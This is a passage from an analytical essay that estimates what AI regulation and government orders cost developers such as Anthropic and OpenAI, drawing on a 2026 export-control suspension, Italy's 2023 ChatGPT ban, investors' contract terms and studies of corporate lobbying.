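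The department lifted the controls at the end of June, and access began returning on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The models had been offline for 19 days. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic restored access gradually and added a new filter that blocks attempts to use the models for hacking. If the filter also blocks harmless requests, some of the order's cost will continue after the suspension.

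Anthropic has not published a figure for the lost revenue, but the direct loss was probably small. Customers could still use its older models, and few are likely to have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. In July, the company's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, or about $3.4 billion per 19 days, the length of the suspension. If the suspension cut sales by a tenth, Anthropic lost about $340 million in revenue. At the 44% margin that Rolfes estimated, that is about $150 million of profit, or 0.015% of the company's valuation of nearly $1 trillion at the time.

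If the suspension had left Anthropic permanently 19 days behind schedule, its sales would be about 2% lower at Khan's growth rate, a loss of roughly $20 billion. There is little sign of this. The company's valuation rose by half between June and its share offering in November, although growth that strong could easily hide a 2% loss.

Anthropic had no daily share price from which to measure the order's effect on its value. Private share sales are a poor substitute because outsiders often don't know when the buyer and seller agreed on the price. A prediction-market contract on Anthropic's value at listing would reflect the order, but also the company's growth, its rivals' models and investor sentiment across the market.

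Amazon's share price wouldn't help much either, even though Roytburg reports that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Suppose that Amazon owned 15% of Anthropic and the order lowered Anthropic's value by 2%. Amazon would lose $3 billion, less than 0.15% of its own value if it was worth more than $2 trillion.

Analysts were more concerned that it could happen again. "Heck yeah there's regulatory risk," the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg. Linthicum expected the two sides to settle within 48 hours and the dispute to recur six weeks later. The settlement took about two weeks longer than that. Linthicum also thought that OpenAI might hesitate before releasing its next model and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers at home. GlobalCapital urged Europe to reduce its dependence on American models. A foreign bank that adds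 a second supplier may keep it after Fable 5 returns, so this loss of business could outlast the order, though none of these commentators estimated its size.

### The Pentagon as a lost customer

Anthropic lost a customer, not a product, when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Roytburg. It also said it would no longer rely on a single AI provider, so some of that work would probably stay with Anthropic's rivals even if the courts overturned the label.

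The contract the Pentagon awarded Anthropic in 2025 was small, worth up to $200 million over two years. Losing $100 million a year from revenue of $65 billion would reduce sales by 0.15%. If value falls in proportion to sales, that would lower the June valuation by about $1.5 billion.

Other customers' reactions matter far more. If companies that work for the Pentagon or want to avoid trouble with the government had bought less from Anthropic and permanently cut its revenue by 5%, the same calculation would give a loss of $50 billion. The 5% is only an illustration, but the size of the loss shows why Anthropic's prospectus warned about private customers as well as federal contracts. The label may also have made investors take the June order more seriously, since the order was the government's second action against the company in a few months.

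### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy on 30 March 2023, ten days after a security flaw had let some users see other people's chats. OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March and restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The ban came without warning, which makes it unusually suitable for an event study, but OpenAI had no share price, so researchers studied its customers instead.

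Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian companies with 228 from the rest of the EU and the United Kingdom that were similar in industry, size and profitability. They classed companies as exposed if those companies were in professional services or the information sector, where ChatGPT can help with many tasks. "Exposed" here means able to use AI, while elsewhere it refers to a company's sensitivity to a rule. The researchers compared share returns over the four weeks of the ban.

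Exposed Italian companies underperformed by an estimated 8.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.6% to 15.8%. Their shares did not fall by 8.7%, however. The estimate is a difference between two gaps:

- In Italy, exposed companies did about 4.0 percentage points worse than other companies, after allowing for differences such as size and recent returns.
- In the other countries, exposed companies did 4.7 points better than other companies.

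More than half of the estimate therefore comes from the good performance of exposed companies elsewhere. This comparison is right if Italian companies would have shared in those gains without the ban. The paper supports this assumption by showing a similar result when only British companies are used for comparison. It also finds no such gap after Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's government debt in August 2022, which suggests that exposed companies are not simply more sensitive to bad news about Italy.

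Three features of the study make the size of the effect doubtful.

First, most of the gap opened after the first three days. A portfolio that bet on exposed Italian companies and against the others lost 1.5% in those three days and 5.5% over the whole ban. Investors may have taken time to understand the news, but other news could also have affected prices over the four weeks. Large companies count for more in the estimate, and the information sector includes telecoms and broadcasting, so bad news at one big Italian telecoms company could noticeably affect the result.

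Second, the loss did not reverse in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban damaged confidence in the future of AI in Italy. The loss may also have persisted because something other than the ban caused it. Nvidia's shares, by contrast, rose when the government relaxed its restriction.

Third, 8.7% is a large loss for four weeks without a chatbot that had been public for only four months. Employees could also get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, an early study of more than 8,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian output fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Their replacement for that paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir, 2024),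 found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

The ban had no significant effect on the Italian stock market as a whole. Smaller and younger companies did worse than large, established ones, which fits the idea that ChatGPT had been helping them compete. In its summary of *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the asset manager Mirova concludes that investors may value access to AI as an input to production. That reading is reasonable, but it concerns companies that use AI rather than OpenAI, which may have lost very little from a four-week ban in one country.

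The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract does not mention the 8.7% estimate. During the ban, analysts in Italy published fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. This could itself have affected Italian share prices, so the earlier estimate is harder to interpret as lost productivity.

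### What carries over to safety and transparency laws?

Estimates from these orders apply to a safety law only to the extent that the law can stop a product. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on reports and fines, so Nvidia's loss is almost no guide to what they would cost. The EU AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine one that refuses. The Senate draft would create a similar power in the United States.

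Even a rarely used power of this kind could matter more to investors than the fines. Suppose a law created a 5% chance each year of a suspension that cost a developer 2% of its value. The expected loss would be 0.1% of its value a year. Continued indefinitely and discounted at 10% a year, with no growth, that equals 1% of the company's value today. For Anthropic at $2.0 trillion, it would be $20 billion, ten times the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. If a suspension instead cost 0.015% of the company's value, the smaller estimate of the June loss, the total would be $150 million. Most of the uncertainty is about whether customers come back after a suspension.

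The June order also shows that a rule can affect more people than its text suggests. The government restricted access for foreign nationals, and Anthropic cut off all users because it could not safely separate foreign nationals from the rest. A safety law that banned one dangerous use of a model could have the same effect if the developer had no reliable way to block only that use.

Other parts of the losses would be smaller under a statute. Nvidia had to write off chips because the licence requirement took effect without notice. The RAISE Act takes effect just over a year after Governor Hochul first signed it in December 2025, and the AI Act gave developers a year or more for most of its duties, so companies could change their plans before spending the money. An export control also closes a market to American sellers while leaving it open to Chinese ones. A safety law that applied to every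 developer selling in a country would not give foreign rivals that advantage.

A law could even reduce the risk that worried Anthropic's investors in June. Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained to Roytburg that there was "nothing open and public about how we are determining this". If a statute specified which tests a model must pass and how quickly officials must decide, developers could prepare for the tests and investors could estimate the chance of failure. That benefit depends on the statute replacing sudden orders. If the Commerce Department kept its power to restrict models through export controls, developers would risk both failing the tests and receiving a sudden order.

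## What do private investors write into their terms about regulation?

Private investors can agree by contract who bears the loss if a regulator blocks a deal or a new law reduces a company's value. In the known terms of OpenAI's and Anthropic's financings, payment depends on corporate restructuring, permission to buy the shares and commercial targets. None of these terms explicitly mentions an AI safety law, but the companies blacked out some conditions in the contracts they published.

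### How a contract divides the risk

Unlike a buyer of listed shares, who pays at once and bears any later loss, a private investor may sign a contract months or years before paying, so the contract has to cover what happens if the law changes in between. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI's funding round and up to $35 billion later. The contract for the later investment, attached to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), contains most of the usual clauses for this.

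Companies that raise money make formal statements about themselves, usually including that they comply with the law. If a statement is false, the investor may be able to refuse payment or claim damages. OpenAI's statements must still be true when Amazon pays, apart from minor errors, and OpenAI's chief executive or finance chief must certify this. Such statements protect an investor against hidden violations but offer little protection against an expensive new law, because a company that pays to comply hasn't broken any promise.

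A material-adverse-change clause lets an investor withdraw if the company's business gets much worse before payment. In takeover agreements, lawyers usually exclude changes in law, unless the change hurts the company much more than its competitors. Under such terms, an investor would still have to pay if Congress passed a licensing law for all developers, but might be able to withdraw after an order against only that company. Amazon's contract with OpenAI uses a related term, "Material Adverse Effect". For most of OpenAI's statements, Amazon can refuse to pay over an error only if the error would have such an effect.

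Courts set that threshold high. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware court let a buyer abandon its takeover of a drug company partly because violations of rules on drug data would cost about 21% of the company's value. Delaware law also governs Amazon's contract. The AI Act's maximum fine, at about 0.1% of Anthropic's value, would fall far below that threshold.

Contracts also set conditions that must be met before the investor pays. Amazon doesn't have to pay for its OpenAI shares until it has the "Specified Regulatory Approvals", and it can't be forced to make a purchase that a law or court order prohibits. If it can lawfully buy only some of the shares, it must buy those first. The list of approvals is blacked out, but the contract limits them to those needed for the lawful sale of the shares, so a government decision to block one of OpenAI's models would not count as a missing approval.

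Another condition depends on a "Specified Event", whose definition is also blacked out. OpenAI must tell Amazon within two business days after OpenAI's senior managers learn of one. The contract postpones payment in the same way for a missing approval and an unresolved Specified Event, and it mentions the two together in the rule on shares that Amazon can't yet lawfully buy. This suggests the event may concern whether Amazon's purchase is legal, but it could be something else.

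Amazon's price is fixed at about $688 a share until its commitment expires, on 31 December 2028 at the latest. If a law cut OpenAI's value by 20% before Amazon paid, Amazon could have to pay $35 billion for shares worth $28 billion. OpenAI can require the purchase when it prepares to go public or after a "Mandatory Funding Event", which GeekWire points out the filing does not define either.

Convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, can expose investors to regulatory risk in different ways. Before Anthropic listed, Amazon held notes that would convert into 1.84 billion shares whatever the share price. Seven of Anthropic's suppliers had instead agreed to spend $26.0 billion at the offering price. Amazon's claim was worth about $16.6 billion more at $83 a share than at $74, the middle of the proposed range, according to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If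 bad regulatory news had lowered the price from $83 to $74, Amazon would have lost that amount, while the suppliers would have received 38 million more shares for the same money.

Large private investors usually negotiate information rights as well, such as regular financial statements and access to the company's records. These rights may let them learn of a problem with a regulator before outsiders do, but don't compensate them for a costly law.

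### AI in the model documents

American start-ups and their investors often begin with model contracts from the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) calls these contracts the industry benchmark. The October 2025 update added standard wording for investments paid in instalments. Mondaq warns founders that vague milestones and overly broad conditions can make such deals risky.

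NVCA's *Model Legal Documents* highlights two changes in law, both concerning national security. One restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. The other governs bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China. An AI start-up with Chinese links may therefore have to make statements to its investors about those links, however safe its models are.

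The British model agreement covers AI more directly. According to Northridge Law's *Early-stage investments*, companies now give investors comprehensive warranties about AI and how they use it. An optional clause obliges a company to provide documents and other help that investors reasonably require for regulatory matters. Investors could bring a claim if a warranty about a developer's past conduct proved false, but they would normally bear the risk of a law passed after they invested.

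### OpenAI's restructuring

The best-reported regulatory condition in AI finance concerned OpenAI's corporate form. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and investors wanted the company to become a more conventional for-profit business. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that some investors in that round could renegotiate or take back their money if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. Computing's *OpenAI’s record funding round comes with strings attached* describes a similar right to withdraw.

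A repayment right gets investors their money back only if the company can repay. OpenAI was raising the money to spend it, so investors would probably have had to wait for new funding or accept better terms instead of cash. The right would still have strengthened their position in a renegotiation.

SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, made its condition much more explicit. In March 2025 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, starting with $10 billion in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second instalment would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI restructured by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise.

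SoftBank's total commitment could therefore fall from $40 billion to $20 billion. OpenAI's funding could fall by only $10 billion, because SoftBank planned for co-investors to provide $10 billion of the larger sum, and NBC Philadelphia reported that they would still do so. SoftBank's own contribution would have fallen from $30 billion to $20 billion, leaving OpenAI with $30 billion in total. OpenAI could also look for new investors to make up the difference, according to Fortune (2025).

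OpenAI's restructuring needed the agreement of Microsoft, already a large investor, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could have blocked it. The attorneys general had this power because they oversee charities, not because of any AI law. They still obtained commitments about safety oversight from OpenAI before letting the restructuring proceed.

If the attorneys general had blocked the restructuring, OpenAI would have received less cash but kept the shares it would have sold for it. The loss would have come from a lower value for the whole company and any difficulty in replacing the money, so neither $10 billion nor $20 billion measures what the decision would have cost.

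SoftBank valued OpenAI at $260 billion, before the new money, for both instalments. Suppose a blocked restructuring would have reduced that value by 30%, or $78 billion. By investing $10 billion less of its own money at the old price, SoftBank would have avoided overpaying by about $3 billion. If it saw a 20% chance of a block when it signed, that protection was worth about $600 million.

The 30% and 20% are only illustrations, and the contract doesn't reveal SoftBank's own estimates. SoftBank's willingness to invest another $10 billion at the same price after a failure might mean that it expected little damage, or equally that it thought failure was unlikely or badly wanted a larger stake. There is some evidence that investors expected approval to add value. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised the AI company Stability AI on its fundraising, told Transformer for its article *Is OpenAI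 being fair to its non-profit?* that ending the charity's control would significantly improve OpenAI's value to investors.

OpenAI met the deadline. On 25 October 2025, Reuters (2025) relayed a report that SoftBank's board had approved the larger payment, provided the restructuring went through. OpenAI completed the restructuring three days later, after 18 months of negotiation, according to *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit*. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December. Other investors contributed $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion, as SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) records.

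Two months later SoftBank committed another $30 billion. Its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only "customary closing conditions". SoftBank no longer needed special protection against a blocked restructuring, and it doesn't appear to have asked for similar protection against future AI laws.

### Anthropic's milestones

Anthropic's largest backers made much of their funding conditional on business results. In April 2026, Google committed $10 billion immediately and another $30 billion if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) examines the contracts attached to Anthropic's S-1, which allow Google to tie the $30 billion to revenue targets and make some of Amazon's funding depend on computing capacity.

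A revenue target can shift regulatory risk onto the company even if the terms don't mention regulation. If a government delayed a new model and Anthropic missed its target as a result, Google might be able to withhold money when Anthropic needed it. Google might also be able to withhold it if Anthropic missed the target because customers preferred a rival's model. Similarly, local limits on data centres could affect Anthropic's funding through Amazon's capacity condition.

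Broadcom is instead protected by a higher interest rate. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes rather than cash rent for chips. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, but those issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. On the full $42 billion, the difference would be almost $1.7 billion a year. A new law could trigger the higher rate if it was severe enough to make Anthropic break its agreement with Broadcom.

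Competition law may have influenced the form of these investments. Amazon and Google together own nearly 30% of Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*), but their shares carry no votes. Amazon's stake is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. These limits make it harder for a competition authority to argue that either company controls Anthropic, though the companies may have agreed to them for other reasons.

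| Financing | What the payment depended on | Money affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Restructuring within two years | Part of $6.6 billion |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, March 2025 | Restructuring by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some cases | $20 billion of a $40 billion commitment |
| Amazon in OpenAI, February 2026 | Approvals for the share sale, other known conditions and undisclosed events | $35 billion |
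| SoftBank in OpenAI, February 2026 | Customary closing conditions | $30 billion |
| Google in Anthropic, April 2026 | Revenue targets | $30 billion |

The known investment terms that depend on a government decision concern OpenAI's corporate form or the right to buy its shares. None depends on whether Congress passes an AI safety law or a regulator allows a model's release. These findings cover only OpenAI and Anthropic, not xAI or the French developer Mistral.

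One likely reason is that it can be hard to tell whether a safety law has triggered a condition. It was easy to check whether OpenAI had completed its restructuring by the deadline, but investors and a company could argue for years about whether a new law had seriously damaged the business. They could avoid this by tying the condition to a clear event, such as an order that keeps a flagship model off the market for 90 days. But investors competing for shares have limited power to demand such terms, and SoftBank's co-investors wanted a larger stake in OpenAI than the original plan offered.

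### Why private valuations reveal little

Protective terms can hide a discount for regulatory risk. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $100 each without the risk of a ban, but there is a 10% chance of a ban that would force a sale of the company at half that value. An ordinary share is therefore worth $95. An investor with the right to get its money back first might still pay about $100, provided the sale would raise enough to repay everyone with that right.

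The company's headline valuation would be that $100 multiplied by the total number of shares, including ordinary shares worth $95 each, so it would include no discount for the ban. SoftBank's OpenAI investment was due to become shares with such a right, which would last until OpenAI went public and the shares became ordinary ones.

Outsiders can't correct for most of these terms because the details are secret. SEC rules let companies redact contract details that they treat as confidential and consider immaterial. Anthropic used this rule to withhold the revenue targets that determine whether it receives $30 billion from Google, so outsiders can't tell how much bad regulatory news it could absorb before missing those targets.

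Private prices also change too rarely to show the effect of a single decision. For the second quarter of 2026, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion, according to a company filing quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The Commerce Department issued its order against Anthropic's models in June of that quarter, but the gain came from a funding round whose $965 billion valuation was public eight days before the order.

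Amazon adjusts the value of those shares when there is a new sale price, so the order could not affect that value directly. The third-quarter adjustment was only $39 million. Webull's *Anthropic's IPO* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June. Even if the order contributed to the slowdown, Amazon's figure would not show it.

Estimates that companies update every quarter can differ widely. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared three values for Anthropic on 30 September, each expressed per ordinary share:

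| Who valued what | Value per share |
|---|---|
| Amazon, its preferred shares | $56.40 |
| Anthropic, Amazon's convertible notes | $70.91 |
| Amazon, the same convertible notes | $79.44 |

Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion, almost eight times the maximum fine Anthropic could face under the AI Act. Some difference is normal because Anthropic's figure reflects its own creditworthiness, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for one this large. A researcher comparing Amazon's valuation of the preferred shares with its valuation of the notes would see a difference of about 40% on a single day, without any change in regulation.

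A private company can also wait for a dispute with a regulator to end before it sells shares. If many companies do this, most of the available share prices will come from calmer periods, and researchers will underestimate how much regulatory news affects the companies' value.

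## How large a motive to oppose a rule does a valuation imply?

A company has a financial motive to fight a rule if the value it expects to save is greater than the cost of the campaign. The most it should pay is the value it would lose under the rule, multiplied by the fall in the rule's probability that its spending would buy:

Maximum spending = L × Δp

The value to a company of opposing a rule is the loss the rule would cause multiplied by the reduction in its probability. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and a rule would cost it 1% of that value. The loss is $15 billion, so lowering the rule's chance by one percentage point is worth $150 million. That figure is an upper limit on what the company should spend to get that reduction, not a forecast of what it will spend. The company should stop once another dollar of lobbying saves less than a dollar of value, which usually happens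 well below the limit.

A motive of this size can easily go undetected. Even if the rule went from impossible to certain overnight, a 1% fall would be far below the one-day detection threshold of about 4.9% calculated earlier.

| Loss if the rule takes effect | In dollars | Value of lowering its chance by one point | Fall in the share price if its chance rises by ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.5 billion | $15 million | 0.01% |
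| 1% | $15 billion | $150 million | 0.1% |
| 10% | $150 billion | $1.5 billion | 1% |
| 50% | $750 billion | $7.5 billion | 5% |

A company can have a strong reason to lobby against a bill even if its shares barely move on the day the bill advances.

Companies can also preserve value by softening a rule. If the $15 billion rule has a 20% chance of passing, halving its cost is worth $1.5 billion, ten times as much as lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point. A company with a strong motive may therefore support a bill publicly while concentrating on changing its details.

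### The Waxman–Markey study

The fullest test of this reasoning concerns the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The House passed it in June 2009, and the Senate gave up on it in July 2010. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all US lobbying spending in those two years, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*.

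The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode published their study of that spending in 2019. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, describes the method, which had three steps:

1. They used prediction-market prices, as described earlier, to estimate how much each listed company that lobbied on the bill stood to gain or lose. If its shares tended to fall when the bill's chances rose, they classed it as a loser.
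2. They compared each company's stake with its spending in the federal lobbying records.
3. They built a game-theory model of companies trying to influence the bill, and used it to estimate how far the spending had changed the bill's chances.

Companies with more to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying. Those that stood to gain outspent those that stood to lose, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Meng and Rode calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. They multiplied that 13-point drop by the estimated $467 billion in climate damage the bill would have prevented, to get an expected cost to society of about $60 billion.

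The 55% comes from the model, because nobody could observe what the bill's chances would have been without lobbying. According to Contrary Magazine's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*, Meng and Rode also acknowledge they can't be certain how other events affected the bill, including the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy.

A bigger limitation for the question of motive is that federal lobbying reports don't record which side a company took, so Meng and Rode inferred it from the share price. This avoids relying on companies' own statements, but it means the study can't show that companies opposed the bill because it would cost them money. The classification also produced some surprises. Contrary Magazine lists the oil company Chevron, which spent $18 million on lobbying, among the winners. Chevron may have expected to gain, or the estimate for this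 one company may have been wrong.

An earlier paper on the same bill, Meng's *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy* (2014), estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of listed American companies by about $150 billion, or 1%. The method depends heavily on its data. Its two main assumptions are that changes in the contract's price are an unbiased guide to changes in investors' beliefs about the bill, and that, after allowing for ordinary market movements, these price changes are unrelated to the prospects of other climate policies.

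The first assumption is doubtful because only 143 people traded the contract. They exchanged contracts worth $190,000 in total, and one of them bought 38% of the contracts. But Meng found similar results on days when the two largest traders were inactive. Investors had also apparently read the bill closely enough to know who would get free permits. Manufacturers in industries that spent more than 5% of the value of their output on energy could get them, and the shares of companies just above that line did about six percentage points better than the shares of those just below it.

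The 2014 paper also found that spending rose with the stakes, but found no significant difference between winners and losers in the return on lobbying. The claim that losers lobby more effectively is therefore less well supported than the link between stakes and spending.

If the bill would have cost shareholders $150 billion, a 13-point fall in its chances was worth almost $20 billion to them, about 28 times what companies on both sides spent.

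### What would a study of AI laws need?

The main thing missing is a well-traded prediction market on a particular AI bill. At the end of May 2026, Polymarket traders gave a federal AI safety bill a 13% chance of becoming law by 2027 (Miller 2026, *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*). They had traded about $99,000, half the total in Meng's thin market. A similar contract on the exchange Kalshi had attracted only about $7,100 by early June (ClearMarket, *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*).

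Kalshi's contract also covers very different laws. Under the rules shown in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, it would pay out if Congress banned the creation of large language models or merely stopped companies from using them to deal with customers. A rise in its price would therefore be weak evidence of the expected cost to a developer. A contract on chip exports is more specific, because its terms name a qualifying bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Struct's *Will AI chip export licensing become law this year*, but it would be more useful for studying Nvidia than Anthropic.

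Waxman–Markey was also the only climate bill that Congress seriously considered at the time. AI developers face a Senate draft, a proposed ban on superintelligence and several state laws at once. News about one may change the chances of another, which would violate Meng's second assumption.

A similar study of frontier AI companies would also have a small sample. Meng studied 234 listed companies that lobbied on the bill, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and OpenAI has no share price. Researchers could add chipmakers, cloud providers and large users of AI, but they would then be measuring the motives of a much wider group.

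They would also have to separate spending on the AI bill from spending on everything else. A lobbying report lists the bills a company lobbied on but gives only one total for all of them. In 2014, Meng counted $1.5 billion in reports that mentioned Waxman–Markey or related bills, more than twice the later figure. The problem would be worse for Alphabet or Meta, which are also concerned with privacy and competition law.

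### Does a loss always lead a company to fight?

A rule can cost a company money and still raise its value. Suppose a licensing law costs a developer worth $1.5 trillion 1% of its value in delays but brings it customers worth 1.5% from rivals that can't get a licence. The developer gains 0.5%, or $7.5 billion, so it should pay up to $75 million to make the law one percentage point more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that big technology companies are well placed to obtain laws that benefit them. It draws on the economists George Stigler and Sam Peltzman, who argued that an industry with a lot at stake will organise while voters, who each lose a little, will not. A share price reflects the net effect of a law, but an estimate based only on the cost of compliance could imply that a company has a motive to oppose a law it would gain from.

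Companies may also leave the lobbying to others. If a rule would cost each of four developers $15 billion, lowering its chance of passing by one percentage point is worth $600 million to the group but only $150 million to each company. If the campaign cost $200 million, no company would pay for it alone, even though the four together would gain three times that amount. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem. The problem should be less serious in an industry with a few very large companies, since each has enough at stake to justify some lobbying of its own. In the Waxman–Markey records, trade and advocacy groups accounted for only about 5% of the spending.

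Managers decide how much to spend, and they may not act in shareholders' interest. Claims Journal's *Study* (2012) describes research on 943 companies over 11 years, in which those that spent more on federal politics performed worse on average. That could be because struggling companies turn to the government for help. Mother Jones' *New Study* (2014) describes a paper in which Russell Sobel and Rachel Graefe-Anderson found that top executives captured the benefits of political connections.

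Other evidence is more favorable to managers. *Politics and Finance*, a research review by Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025), concludes that political ties are generally associated with higher shareholder value, though they can be costly when politics is disrupted. Investors also seem to think that lobbying makes companies more valuable. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms* finds that when Congress tightened the rules on lobbying in 2007, shares in the companies that lobbied most for their size fell further than others. The formula is probably least reliable for Anthropic, because its founders hold a majority of the votes on general matters through a company, and Anthropic supports rules that it says could slow its growth.

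Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, energy shares rose 4% and clean-energy shares fell 6.5%, according to *How Election Shocks Impact Markets* (2025). Those moves reflect the policies investors expected, whether or not they were later adopted. A developer's managers know more than investors about how hard a safety rule would be to meet. If investors expect the rule to reduce the company's value by 1% but managers expect 3%, the managers should value a one-percentage-point fall in the rule's probability at $450 million instead of $150 million. But even a mistaken share price gives managers some reason to oppose the rule if they plan to raise money by selling shares.

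Finally, a share price may already reflect lobbying that investors expect to succeed. Suppose a bill would cost a company $30 billion as drafted, but investors expect lobbyists to halve the damage. The share price would then imply a loss of $15 billion, and a researcher would underestimate the company's reason to keep lobbying. *The Returns to Lobbying on Trade Policy* (2025) offers some evidence that investors do this. Trump's unexpected victory in 2016 ended American participation in the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and shares in companies that had lobbied for it fell by 1.68%. Investors had apparently counted on the agreement. But the companies that lobbied probably had the most to gain from the agreement, so the fall doesn't show how much value their lobbying had added.

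### Why do companies spend so little?

Political spending is tiny compared with the sums at stake, which is hard to explain if it is an investment. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) revived it in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* One estimate they discuss implies that $192,000 of campaign contributions in 1985 secured more than $5 billion for sugar producers over five years. If such returns were normal, companies would be eager to contribute. But 40% of the Fortune 500 had no political action committee (PAC), a fund through which companies give to candidates, and the average PAC contribution was $1,700, far below the legal limit of $10,000.

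In the working paper *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that campaign giving is mainly a form of consumption, which people pay for because they like taking part in politics. They found that only one in four earlier studies supported the idea that contributions buy votes. Their argument applies less well to lobbying, which companies pay for directly.

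Spending can also be low because money buys little influence. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang 2015) covers 538 energy policies that were before Congress in 2007 and 2008. Lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of 0.05 percentage points. If one opponent spent $3 million against a policy and nobody lobbied for it, that chance would fall by at most about 1.2 points. Lobbying still earned an average return of 137% to 152% because the policies were worth so much. The average policy was worth $802 million to the coal group, which spent about $292,000 on each policy it lobbied on.

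Kang's estimates can turn the ceiling into a rough lobbying budget. For a company that would lose $15 billion from a bill with a 20% chance of passing, and that lobbied alone, the best budget would be about $16 million, or about a thousandth of the potential loss. Spending that much would lower the bill's chance of passing by about 0.4 percentage points and the company's expected loss by $58 million. Each dollar beyond the $16 million would save less than a dollar. Kang warns against applying the results to other subjects or other Congresses, so this figure is only an indication.

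The 13 points that Meng and Rode attribute to lobbying are far above Kang's average, but the two studies cover very different cases. More than 70% of Kang's policies never reached the floor of either house. Waxman–Markey passed one house and involved companies from much of the economy. The most contested AI bills may be more like Waxman–Markey than like an obscure energy subsidy.

Like Meng and Rode, Kang also found that opponents get more for their money than supporters, though this result disappeared with a different formula for the effect of lobbying. There is good reason to expect such an advantage, because a bill has to survive every stage from the committee to the president's signature, so its opponents need to win only once. If opponents do have this advantage, an AI developer would find it easier to stop a rule than to get one passed.

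Companies also influence policy in ways that lobbying reports don't cover. Bombardini and Trebbi (2025), in *The Political Power of Firms*, added up large companies' campaign contributions, lobbying, politically useful charity, connections and ability to mobilise employees as voters. The total averaged about $7 million a company, or 0.05% of revenue, in 2015 and 2016. At that rate, a company with Anthropic's annualised July revenue of $65 billion would spend about $33 million across all its political interests, less than a quarter of the $150 million that a single point is worth in the example.

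Their total leaves out "dark money", which companies can give to political groups without disclosing it. It also leaves out threats. If a company gets a legislator to drop a bill by threatening to fund a rival candidate, it never has to spend the money.

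## Do companies' positions on AI rules follow what they stand to lose?

Companies usually oppose the AI rules that would cost them most, but their potential losses alone don't predict their positions. Nvidia opposes the export controls that have cost it billions of dollars. But Anthropic pays to promote rules that it says could slow its growth, and companies with similar exposure have taken opposite sides on the same rule.

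### What the financial motive predicts

If money decides a company's position, the company should oppose rules that would lower its value and support rules that would raise it, including rules that hurt the company but help it overall by hurting its rivals more. It should try hardest to influence a rule when its possible loss, multiplied by how much it can change the rule's chance of passing, is largest. Its position should also shift when its financial exposure to the rule changes.

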